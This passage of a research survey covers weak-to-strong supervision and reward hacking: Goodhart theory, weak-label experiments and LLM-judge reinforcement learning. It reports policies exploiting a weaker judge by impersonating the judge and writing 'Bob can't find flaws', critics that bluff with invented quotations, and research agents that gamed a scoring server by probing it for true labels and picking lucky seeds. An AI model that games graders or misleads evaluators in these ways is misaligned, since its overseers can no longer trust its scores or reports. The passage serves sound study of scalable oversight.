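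They write the reward as the true reward V plus an error X. The result depends on whether the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance that the starting policy's output scores above t is 1/t³. Outputs that score above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion samples. Raising their frequency to one in 1,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward but requires a KL distance of only about 0.02. Raising the frequency of outputs that score above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, at a distance of about 0.0003. With a light tail, where the chance is e^(−t), the same two changes each require a distance of about 10.

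With a heavy tail, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. If the true reward has a light tail, such a policy cannot have gained much true reward, so the increase is almost entirely error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that these policies exist but do not prove that training finds them. With an ordinary penalty on KL distance, they think it more likely that reward and distance will both keep growing, so true reward could grow too. They are more worried about training that caps the distance or steers it towards a fixed value.

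The penalty is enough if error and true reward are independent and both have light tails. In the exponential formula, the factor exp(k × (V + X)) equals exp(kV) × exp(kX), and if X is independent of V, exp(kX) has the same average at every level of V. That average cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so the policy moves towards high true reward just as it would with a perfect grader. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided it has no upper limit.

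Even an unbiased grader can violate the independence assumption. In one of their examples, the grader's errors average zero at every level of true reward, but it makes errors only on middling outputs. Extremely high scores then go almost entirely to middling outputs that the grader happens to overrate, so selecting for ever higher scores stops improving true reward. The convincing wrong answers above violate independence more directly, because the grader overrates them for being a particular kind of wrong answer. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, which rules out a heavy tail, but accuracy still collapses. Bounding the reward only ensures that the collapse requires a substantial KL distance.

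To find out whether real graders have heavy or light tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 random strings, and the larger one also scored 16,000 strings written by a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Most of the results pointed to light tails, although the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for strings with very high rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL distance of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might have found a string that raised it more. They trained no policy, so they didn't test weak supervision itself. Earlier experiments found that true reward falls under heavy optimization against small reward models, and Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because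 error and true reward aren't independent.

### How policy gradient gets there

The exponential formula describes where training ends up for a given penalty. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse the route taken by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO. Their model has one prompt, exact gradients, very small steps and no KL penalty. In its simplest version, each output has its own logit, the number from which the policy computes the output's probability. Training changes the logit at the rate

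p(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

The factor p(y) greatly weakens the push on rare answers. In the worked example, treating each kind of answer as a single output, the initial push is 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.14 on correct answers and 0.001 × 0.33 = 0.0003 on convincing wrong ones. The exponential formula instead favours the convincing wrong answers from the beginning. Policy gradient first concentrates on correct answers, and once nearly all answers have a reward of about 0.90, little remains to drive further change. It may therefore stay near the accurate policy for a long time before any reversal.

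The delay helps here because the policy lingers on correct answers. In general, it can linger on answers that already have high probability under the starting policy and earn above-average reward. Shang and colleagues use this to divide reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones.

Scoring a bad output above the best one can lead to reward hacking. Giving a bad output a middling score can also do harm, though less obviously. If that score is above the initial average and the output is more common than the best one, the policy may concentrate on it and improve much more slowly.

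An error is usually benign if the incorrect reward is below the policy's initial average, because the output generally loses probability anyway. The exception is an error on the best output, which the policy needs to find. Errors on outputs that the starting policy rarely produces are also benign, but only for a limited time. The theorem that covers them requires their total starting probability to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so it doesn't rule out that convincing wrong answers will eventually dominate the policy's outputs.

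Surprisingly, some grader errors are beneficial. When a mediocre output is common and the best output is rare, a policy trained on accurate rewards moves to the mediocre output first and can get stuck there. A grader that wrongly gives the mediocre output a very low reward prevents this. In a small numerical experiment, the best, mediocre and bad outputs had true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, and the policy initially produced the mediocre output 50% of the time. With accurate rewards, the policy stagnated around the mediocre output, but it went straight to the best output when the grader scored the mediocre one at −1.

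Shang and colleagues prove bounds on training time in terms of q, the starting probability of the best output. Training takes at least on the order of q^(−14/13) units of time with accurate rewards, and at most on the order of 1/q with the useful error. The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows without limit as q shrinks, but very slowly. Ignoring constants, it reaches 10 only when q is one in ten trillion.

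They observed a similar effect in a 1.7-billion-parameter language model that had to satisfy two formatting constraints in each answer. A program checked the constraints, so the supervisor was not weak. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model could end up learning only that one if each constraint earned half credit. Rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both, but in the setting they highlight, this worked in about half of the runs, and in the others the model learned neither. With some other pairs of constraints, partial credit taught both and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

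### Can a metric pick out the harmful errors?

Developers commonly evaluate a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test cases in which it scores the preferred answer above the others. Shang and colleagues changed this measure so that it ignores a wrong ranking if the reward model scores all the worse answers below the policy's average reward, since training would probably not push the policy toward those answers. They then trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used another reward model, not used in the training, as a proxy for the true reward.

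Their measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A reward model with 1.8 billion parameters shows how much a single accuracy figure can miss. It ranked 82.8% of the cases correctly, whichever policy trained on it:

| Policy | Change in true reward | Position among the 13 reward models |
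|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.945 | worst |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.969 | worst |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.220 | worst |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.281 | best |

A GPT judge preferred the first policy's trained answers to its original ones less than 1% of the time, so the collapse doesn't depend on the stand-in for the truth. The new measure didn't predict the collapse either, since four other reward models scored lower on it for that policy and still produced gains of 0.35 to 0.42.

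These experiments provide little evidence about weak supervision, because most of the reward models, including the one used in the worst collapse, were larger than the policies they trained. They do support the theoretical claim that a grader's effect depends on the policy as well as on the grader. A measure that ignores what the policy is likely to write can't capture this dependence. Later experiments test the policy's exposure to particular errors as a predictor.

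### Exploration, updates and new prompts

The exponential formula assumes that training can find every output with a positive starting probability. If convincing wrong answers started at one in a billion, they would still become as common as correct ones at k ≈ 225 under the formula. But a policy that writes 64 solutions per step, as in Wang's experiment, would almost certainly never produce one in a normal run, so the grader would never reward one. In the fuller version of Shang and colleagues' model, however, rewarding one output also raises the logits of outputs with similar features, which could make a convincing error more likely before the policy has ever written one.

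The path that training takes also matters in other ways. Some developers periodically reset the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy. The formula implies that m rounds of training with these resets are equivalent to one round with m times the pressure. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) confirmed the equivalence for the reward model's score, but found that true reward was significantly higher with resets. Experiments that plot true reward against KL distance therefore measure something the formula can't predict.

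The grader also stays fixed in all of these analyses. In practice, developers can retrain it on the policy's latest outputs, and optimization makes its worst errors easier to find by making them more common. At k = 20, convincing wrong answers make up 1% of outputs, ten times their initial share, while accuracy is still 99%. A sample of 300 outputs would contain about three of them, and lowering their reward below 0.90 at that point would prevent the reversal. But the reviewer must be able to tell that these answers are wrong, and a weak supervisor may not be able to.

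Finally, the theory treats each prompt separately, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so both better problem-solving methods and answer styles that fool the grader can spread from training prompts to new ones. In Shang and colleagues' worst run, true reward fell by 1.945 on training prompts and by 1.960 on test prompts from the same dataset.

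## Experiments with fixed labels from a weaker model

With fixed labels, the result depends on how many of the supervisor's errors the student copies. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published the founding study of this question in December 2023. They used a series of language models built like GPT-4 and pretrained on the same data, with pretraining compute that varied by a factor of about ten million. The supervisors had far less pretraining than their students and were generally less accurate when both learned from true labels. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this series, not GPT-2 itself.

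### Language, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues took the language tasks from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, and turned them into yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer. In the chess task, the model was given the moves leading up to a puzzle and had to name the best next move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two replies people had preferred. The data for this task came from the training of ChatGPT's reward models.

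| Task | PGR after plain training on weak labels | With a larger student | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises | A loss that rewards confidence |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to about 0.4 when the gap is small | Falls | Going through intermediate model sizes |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Changes little | Extra training on the text of the replies |

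Burns and colleagues summarize the language results by saying that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplies the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median was only about a quarter of the gap.

In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors ended up worse at the puzzles than the same model without fine-tuning. PGR measures improvement over the supervisor's score, not over the student's own starting point, so it can be positive even when training on weak labels has made the student worse.

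Chess students did well when the gap between supervisor and student was small and badly when it was large, so Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping, which replaces one large gap with several small ones. The weakest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which labelled new puzzles for a still larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the final student. This raised PGR, especially for the largest students. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling, where PGR had not fallen as the gap grew.

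The low PGR for reward modelling matters most in practice because RLHF uses a reward model as the grader. PGR rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the student first learned to predict the text of all the replies, good and bad, without seeing which ones people preferred. It reached between 0.3 and 0.4 when training was also stopped at the best moment, which requires true labels to identify. Burns and colleagues did not train a policy against any of these reward models, so their results provide little evidence of how reliable the models would be as graders during such training.

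### How the confidence loss works

The largest improvement on the language tasks came from a change to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. A student trained in the plain way pays a penalty for every departure from the weak label. The confidence loss adds a second penalty for departing from the student's own current answer:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer as 0 or 1)

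CE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for assigning low probability to the target. The student's own answer counts as 1 if the student gives yes a probability above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The threshold changes with each batch so that exactly half of the examples lie above it, which uses the fact that half of the true answers are yes. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

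This is the same as training on a blend of the two targets. Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.3 that a statement is true, while the student gives 0.9, which is above the threshold and so counts as 1. At the start, the target is 0.3, and training pulls the student towards "false". Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student can keep its answer. Even a supervisor that was certain of "false" would only bring the target down to 0.75. For the largest students, α passes 0.5 after about 13% of training. From then on, the target for an example favors the student's current answer whatever the weak label is, although labels on other examples can still change that answer.

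With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, and the student's agreement with its supervisor's mistakes fell sharply. But once α is high, the method reinforces the student's own answers whether they are right or wrong, so most of them need to be right, as they probably were here. On seven of the datasets, Burns and colleagues gave their models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, without any fine-tuning. For the largest models, this was often competitive with fine-tuning on true labels, which suggests that the models' existing knowledge was already easy to elicit.

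The method also did slightly worse than plain training for small students, and its balancing step is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against true labels many times during development, which a developer could not do on a task that nobody can grade. To guard against overfitting, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of this process.

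### How much the students copied

The students did copy some errors. Burns and colleagues found that students' agreement with their supervisors was consistently high in all three tasks, and often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. When agreement exceeds accuracy, the two must share some wrong answers. For example, if a supervisor answers 70% of the test questions correctly and the student agrees with it on 80%, they share wrong answers on at least 10%.

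The student copied more of its supervisor's errors as training went on. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before it had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked would have given a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping when accuracy on the weak labels peaked. For reward modelling, stopping at the true-label peak would have raised PGR by about 5 points over training to the end. These declines match the theoretical account in which a student learns the truth first and its supervisor's errors later.

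Larger students, however, copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones. This is surprising because larger students train on the same objective and have more capacity to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data.

To test whether the kind of error matters, they built artificial supervisors by training simple linear classifiers on a mid-sized model's internal features for SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce the supervisor perfectly. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's labels with true labels flipped at random to give the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added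 random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features, and the student recovered roughly the accuracy that the supervisor had before the random errors. The student had filtered out the random errors and kept the supervisor's errors that it could represent, much as the theory of linear students predicts.

The kind of error also mattered when Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models. They made several sets of labels by flipping the same number of true labels in different ways, for example on the longest questions or on those where a well-trained strong model was least sure. PGR varied greatly between the sets, although all had the same accuracy. Students quickly learned to answer the longest questions wrongly when those labels were flipped, but with random errors they often kept improving throughout training.

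In the most extreme case, the prompt ended by stating the weak label and asking the model what it thought, so copying the supervisor took no skill. Average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, although the confidence loss still helped on several datasets. The confidence loss, which worked best on the original tasks, therefore gives little protection when the weak label is trivial to predict.

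A student that follows its supervisor's answers may still represent the truth internally. Burns and colleagues tested this by using true labels to train a linear classifier on each model's internal activity. The classifier was 72% accurate on the original models and 78% accurate on models fine-tuned on weak labels, whose own answers were noticeably less accurate. Fine-tuning on true labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels had thus made the truth easier to extract with a linear classifier, even where the models did not give it as their answer, although training the classifier still required true labels.

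### Two reasons the results may be optimistic

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiments differ from people supervising a superhuman model. One, which they call imitation saliency, is that future models will probably represent people's mistakes better than these students represented a small model's. That would make the mistakes easier to copy and reduce PGR. The experiment with the weak label in the prompt gives an idea of how far PGR could fall.

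The second difference is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining data almost certainly contained questions much like those in the language tasks, answered by people. The strong students had therefore already seen answers at the level they were meant to reach, and the weak labels only had to bring that ability out. No such examples exist for abilities beyond human level, so a model may hold the relevant knowledge in a form that is harder to bring out. Both differences make the measured PGR too high as a forecast for such abilities, so they cannot be expected to cancel.

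A smaller experiment on images removes the leakage. AlexNet, an early image classifier, labelled pictures for DINO models, which had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate, and the weaker supervisor in every case:

| Student | Trained on true labels | Trained on AlexNet's labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO with ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 60.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO with ViT-B/8 | 74.9% | 64.2% | 0.42 |

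Weak-to-strong generalization can therefore happen without examples of the target behaviour in pretraining. The better student was more accurate but recovered less of its gap, as in chess. The experiment trained only a linear classifier on fixed features, so it is weaker evidence about students that can adapt all their parameters to a supervisor's errors.

### When supervisor and student make different mistakes

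PGR varied widely across language tasks, and Burns and colleagues did not establish why. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student gains most from a supervisor whose mistakes differ from its own. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the original language tasks with the confidence loss. Because the original study's models are not public, Goel, Strüber and colleagues followed the set-up that Scherlis and colleagues (2024) had used to reproduce the study with openly available models.

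Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the raw rate of agreement would be misleading. Goel and colleagues correct for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If one model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and another on 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of them. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.4. The full measure applies the same idea to the models' probabilities instead of their final answers. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracies imply.

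The similarity between student and supervisor before the student's training predicted how much the student would improve. The correlation was −0.85, so more similar pairs tended to gain less. Much of this correlation arises because a student has more to gain from a supervisor that is further ahead of it. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which is modest but statistically significant. They note that they have not shown that similarity causes the smaller gains. Showing this would require making two models less alike without changing their skill.

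The supervisors in this experiment were smaller than the students but, at the start, not less accurate. Average accuracy over all runs was as follows:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |

Unlike the students, the supervisors had learned the task from true labels. Of the 7.4 points that the students gained, 4.1 only brought them level with their supervisors. The other 3.3 points are weak-to-strong generalization, which amounts to a PGR of about 0.46 if calculated from these averages. That is close to the "about half" of the original study, but reaching it required the confidence loss, and the gaps between the models were much smaller than in that study.

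Goel and colleagues also found that the weakly trained students were 71.9% accurate on questions that the supervisor got wrong and a student trained on true labels got right. This supports the view that weak labels bring out knowledge the student already has. On questions that the supervisor got right and the truth-trained student got wrong, the weakly trained students were 42.2% accurate, and Goel and colleagues conclude that knowledge also passes from supervisor to student. Some of that 42.2% may be chance, because two training runs of one model rarely miss exactly the same yes-or-no questions. If the transfer is real, though, the usual ceiling in the PGR formula is too low, because a student that combined all the knowledge in the supervisor and the truth-trained student would reach 89.2%.

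Goel and colleagues studied 130 language models and found that, among models of similar ability from different developers, more capable models made more similar mistakes. This is a problem for using one strong model to label data for a slightly stronger one. When both models make the same error, the student's own answer matches the wrong label, and the confidence loss makes the student more confident in that answer.

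### Skewed data

In most of these experiments, the supervisor labels the same kind of data it learned from. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied what happens when the mix of examples differs between the data the supervisor learned from and the data it labels. A spurious correlation is a pattern that usually goes along with the right answer without determining it. In a standard example, most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background. Cows on sand and camels on grass form a minority group that a classifier relying on the background tends to misclassify.

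Suppose this group makes up 5% of the supervisor's training pictures but 40% of the pictures it labels for the student. Liu and colleagues analysed such cases with linear models in the limit of many dimensions and many examples. Both models can represent the true rule exactly, but the weaker supervisor needs more data to find it because its features mix the animal with the background more thoroughly. Given enough weak labels, the student always outperforms its supervisor if the minority share is the same in both datasets, but if the shares differ, it may not do so even with unlimited labels.

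The gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the two shares, whichever is larger. A student can therefore gain less from a better-balanced set of pictures than from one as skewed as the supervisor's. This complicates the advice to collect more balanced data. If only the unlabelled half of the data becomes more balanced, the supervisor has to label more of the cases it handles worst, and its errors on those cases follow a pattern.

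Liu and colleagues found the same tendency on image benchmarks, including one where the model must tell waterbirds from land birds against misleading backgrounds. For large mismatches, they propose training the student a second time, after the usual training, using only the examples where it is most confident and a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. This improved results consistently across 10 pairs of models and required no information about which images belonged to the minority group. Like the confidence loss, the method assumes that a strong student is right more often than its supervisor when the student is confident.

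### Conflicting goals

A student can also lose accuracy when another training objective conflicts with the supervisor's labels. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trained models to recognize which of two replies is less harmful, using labels from a weaker model and a second, conflicting objective. The supervisors were mostly versions of GPT-2, and the students were larger models of up to 7 billion parameters in the main experiments. In one version, the second objective pushed the student further towards the harmful reply whenever it already favoured that reply. In a more realistic version, the student also trained on 4,000 correctly labelled examples of helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

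The second objective caused the students to get some answers wrong that they would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues counted a model as knowing the answer to a case if, after training on true labels, it gave the right reply a probability of at least 0.75. Their "deception score" is the share of the new errors that were on cases the strong model knew and the weak one did not. If the second objective caused 100 errors and 30 of them were on such cases, the score would be 0.3. Errors on such cases matter most for oversight, since the supervisor can't detect them and the student could have avoided them.

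When the students were reward models, scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the smallest supervisor. Most students were still more accurate than their supervisors, so a student could have both a good PGR and a high score. Scores rose as the student became stronger or the supervisor weaker. The wider gap between them explains part of this increase, because it means more cases that only the student knows. But the score grew faster than the proportion of such cases, and Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are themselves more prone to deceive weaker ones.

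A simpler explanation also fits the data. Where the supervisor doesn't know the answer, its label is by definition low-confidence or wrong, so training on it pushes the student only weakly towards the right answer, or away from it. A competing objective will therefore change those answers first, whether or not the student has any sense of what its supervisor knows. Yang and colleagues tried training only on labels that were both correct and confident, and the scores did not improve. But this removes every label in the cases where the supervisor doesn't know the answer, so no training signal there opposes the competing objective. They acknowledge a similar ambiguity in their runs without a competing objective, where they could not separate deception from the effect of the larger share of wrong labels.

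Calling this "deception" therefore overstates what the experiment shows. It is also not exploitation in the sense used for reward training, because no grader approved the wrong answers. The experiment does show that when goals conflict, a substantial part of the damage can occur where a weak supervisor cannot see it. Passing the labels through a model of intermediate strength reduced the score somewhat and raised accuracy, probably because the intermediate model could correctly answer some cases that the weakest one could not.

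### Where PGR stands in 2026

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports the highest recent PGR. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters and belongs to a newer generation. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, and the test set included data from sources not used in training. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including plain training on weak labels, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing results, and their best method reached 0.97 at a total cost of about $18,000.

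Several of the agents' methods build on the idea behind the confidence loss by weighing each weak label against what the student already represents. One of them, which scored 0.78, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example and applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the untrained student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor labels B as better. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such examples, the probability of A becomes 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 73%, and the new label still favours A. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the probability drops to 31%, and the new label favours B. The student trains on these corrected labels, the method uses the student to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability, and the cycle repeats.

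One method, which scored 0.75, keeps only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's internal representations, for instance because similar examples have the same label. Like the averaging within neighbourhoods described earlier, this should work better against scattered errors than systematic ones.

The 0.97 is not comparable to the 0.23 as a measure of what weak labels can do, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that computed each PGR from true labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that the test set had in effect become a validation set. The agents used the repeated scoring to pick lucky random seeds, and some worked out true labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. On coding tasks, they ran the programs instead of judging them. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks. Anthropic's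 *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same project, states that the team detected and disqualified such entries, but repeated scoring against true labels was part of the design.

Results on new tasks are therefore more informative. The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to judging solutions in maths and programming, allowing changes to settings but not to the methods themselves. Anthropic reports that the better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was about twice what human tuning had achieved. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's answers from before training, which were much poorer for code.

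The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production data on which replies people found helpful. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as the Bayesian method that had scored 0.78. They attribute the failure to the base model, whose initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that a better way of eliciting those preferences would have helped.

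## Experiments with reinforcement learning against an LLM judge

When the supervisor gives rewards instead of fixed labels, a policy can first become more accurate than its supervisor and then learn to exploit it. In the clearest example, published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems. The grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed unchanged throughout training.

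### A policy that overtakes its judge

The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. For each problem, the policy produced hidden reasoning and then a visible solution. The judge read the problem and the solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. It did this eight times independently, and the reward was the share of "correct" verdicts, so six out of eight gave a reward of 0.75. The answer key served only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that used it as a verifiable reward.

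The policy started slightly below the judge's solving accuracy of 66.7%, so the judge was the stronger solver at first. Over three training runs, the policy's validation accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6%, then declined while the reward kept rising.

In the same runs, training on the judge's rewards first raised the policy's accuracy above the judge's own accuracy at solving the problems, and further training then undid some of the gain. With the judge's accuracy as the floor and the verifiable-reward run's 77.3% as the ceiling, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.56 at the peak. That is similar to what Burns and colleagues' students recovered on language tasks. However, a developer without true labels could not have told when the peak came.

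Kenton and colleagues follow the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well verdicts match the truth. It is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 when acceptance is unrelated to correctness. For the invented table of 100 answers in the first section, it is

(54 × 28 − 12 × 6) / √(66 × 34 × 60 × 40) = 0.62

If the false-positive rate then rises to 90%, the grader accepts 90% of both right and wrong answers, and MCC drops to 0. In the experiment, MCC fell steadily. A falling MCC, like a falling AUC, doesn't prove exploitation by itself, but the reward also rose while accuracy fell, so there is little doubt that the model was exploiting the grader's errors.

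The policy's most common trick was to add comments written as if by the judge or an imaginary opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60%, nearly all did. It also wrote in a very authoritative tone, took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

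In one example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The policy counted the 128 sets of letters from 1 to 7 that might remain, and assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 next. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters, and including these cases gives 704 orders. The judge accepted the policy's solution, which included the remark "Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the opponent named in the policy's prompt.

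Tricks like this work on almost any problem, which may explain why the policy trained with the judge's reward scored about as well on validation problems as on training problems. With the verifiable reward, the policy scored much higher on training problems. Using only a fifth of the training problems widened the gap far more for the verifiable reward than for the judge's. Kenton and colleagues conclude that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning to solve problems does.

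### Solving is not judging

The policy became more accurate than the judge at solving the problems early in training and kept improving for a while, so the experiment doesn't show that exploitation starts when the policy becomes the better solver. Being able to solve a problem is neither necessary nor sufficient for a judge to notice a bad step in a solution.

The two skills are probably more closely linked here than in many tasks. The judge had to rule only on the final answer, and a flawed solution can still end in the right answer, so after finding a flaw the judge might have to work out the answer itself.

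A side experiment tested whether a model that can judge well can also help a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues kept the solver fixed and used true labels to train a critic in two ways. When rewarded for judging solutions correctly itself, the critic learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well. It improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the Flash Lite judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may change its verdicts too rarely.

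Two simpler ways of helping the judge also failed. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one sped up exploitation, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the policy write short numbered steps gave a lower peak and a steeper decline.

### Adding a critic

Debate was the method that helped. After the solver writes its solution, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and the judge reads both before deciding. If a share r of the verdicts favours the solver, the solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. One model plays both roles with different prompts, and training improves it in both roles at once.

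After training, developers keep only the solver's first answer. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues a case as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. By this reasoning, the critic may lie, as long as the solver ends up more accurate.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | PGR, with the judge's 66.7% as floor | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
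| Judge alone | 72.6% | 0.56 | Declines |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | 0.76 | Holds |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 1 | Holds |

The gain in peak accuracy is only about two points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated answers to the same problem as independent. The debate figure also pools four runs with different settings, and the ceiling comes from a single run.

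Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not decline afterwards. Some of this stability may be due to changes they made to keep the two roles in balance. They cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the solver on only about half of each batch. These changes made debate slower to reach its peak, and could also have delayed exploitation. But they probably don't explain all of the stability, because accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and from then on neither role consistently improved against earlier versions of the other. Late in training, the solver still took shortcuts but did not impersonate the judge.

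Debate worked only with a limit on the length of the critiques. The judge tended to favour the longer text, and in preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, won on almost every problem and caused accuracy to collapse. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse, but they can stop the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues believe that without a restriction like this, debate training will by default produce a critic that exploits the judge.

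Even with the limits, the critic was far from ideal. It pointed out real gaps, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and claimed catastrophic flaws in bold type and capitals. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it received no reward for doing so.

The reward also overrode instructions to the solver. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues prompted the solver to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. Its accuracy started much lower but rose to a similar peak, with or without a critic. They suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. They call this a mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a tendency learned in training.

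### When the critic exploits the judge

In a concurrent study, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of the problems, which were easier than DeepMind's. Kenton and colleagues, who consider their own setting more realistic, think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens.

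The solver's accuracy can rise even while the judge's verdicts get worse, because methods such as GRPO compare solutions to the same problem. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still earn four times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so training still favours them. If the judge rejects every solution, they all earn the same reward and the solver learns nothing from them. The critic's exploitation therefore does most harm when it succeeds equally often against correct and wrong solutions.

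Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker judge by turning off Flash Lite's private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. A policy trained against this judge alone exploited it sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. The reply raised accuracy almost to the level of the ordinary judge with a critic. The critic often bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed when the solver didn't reply.

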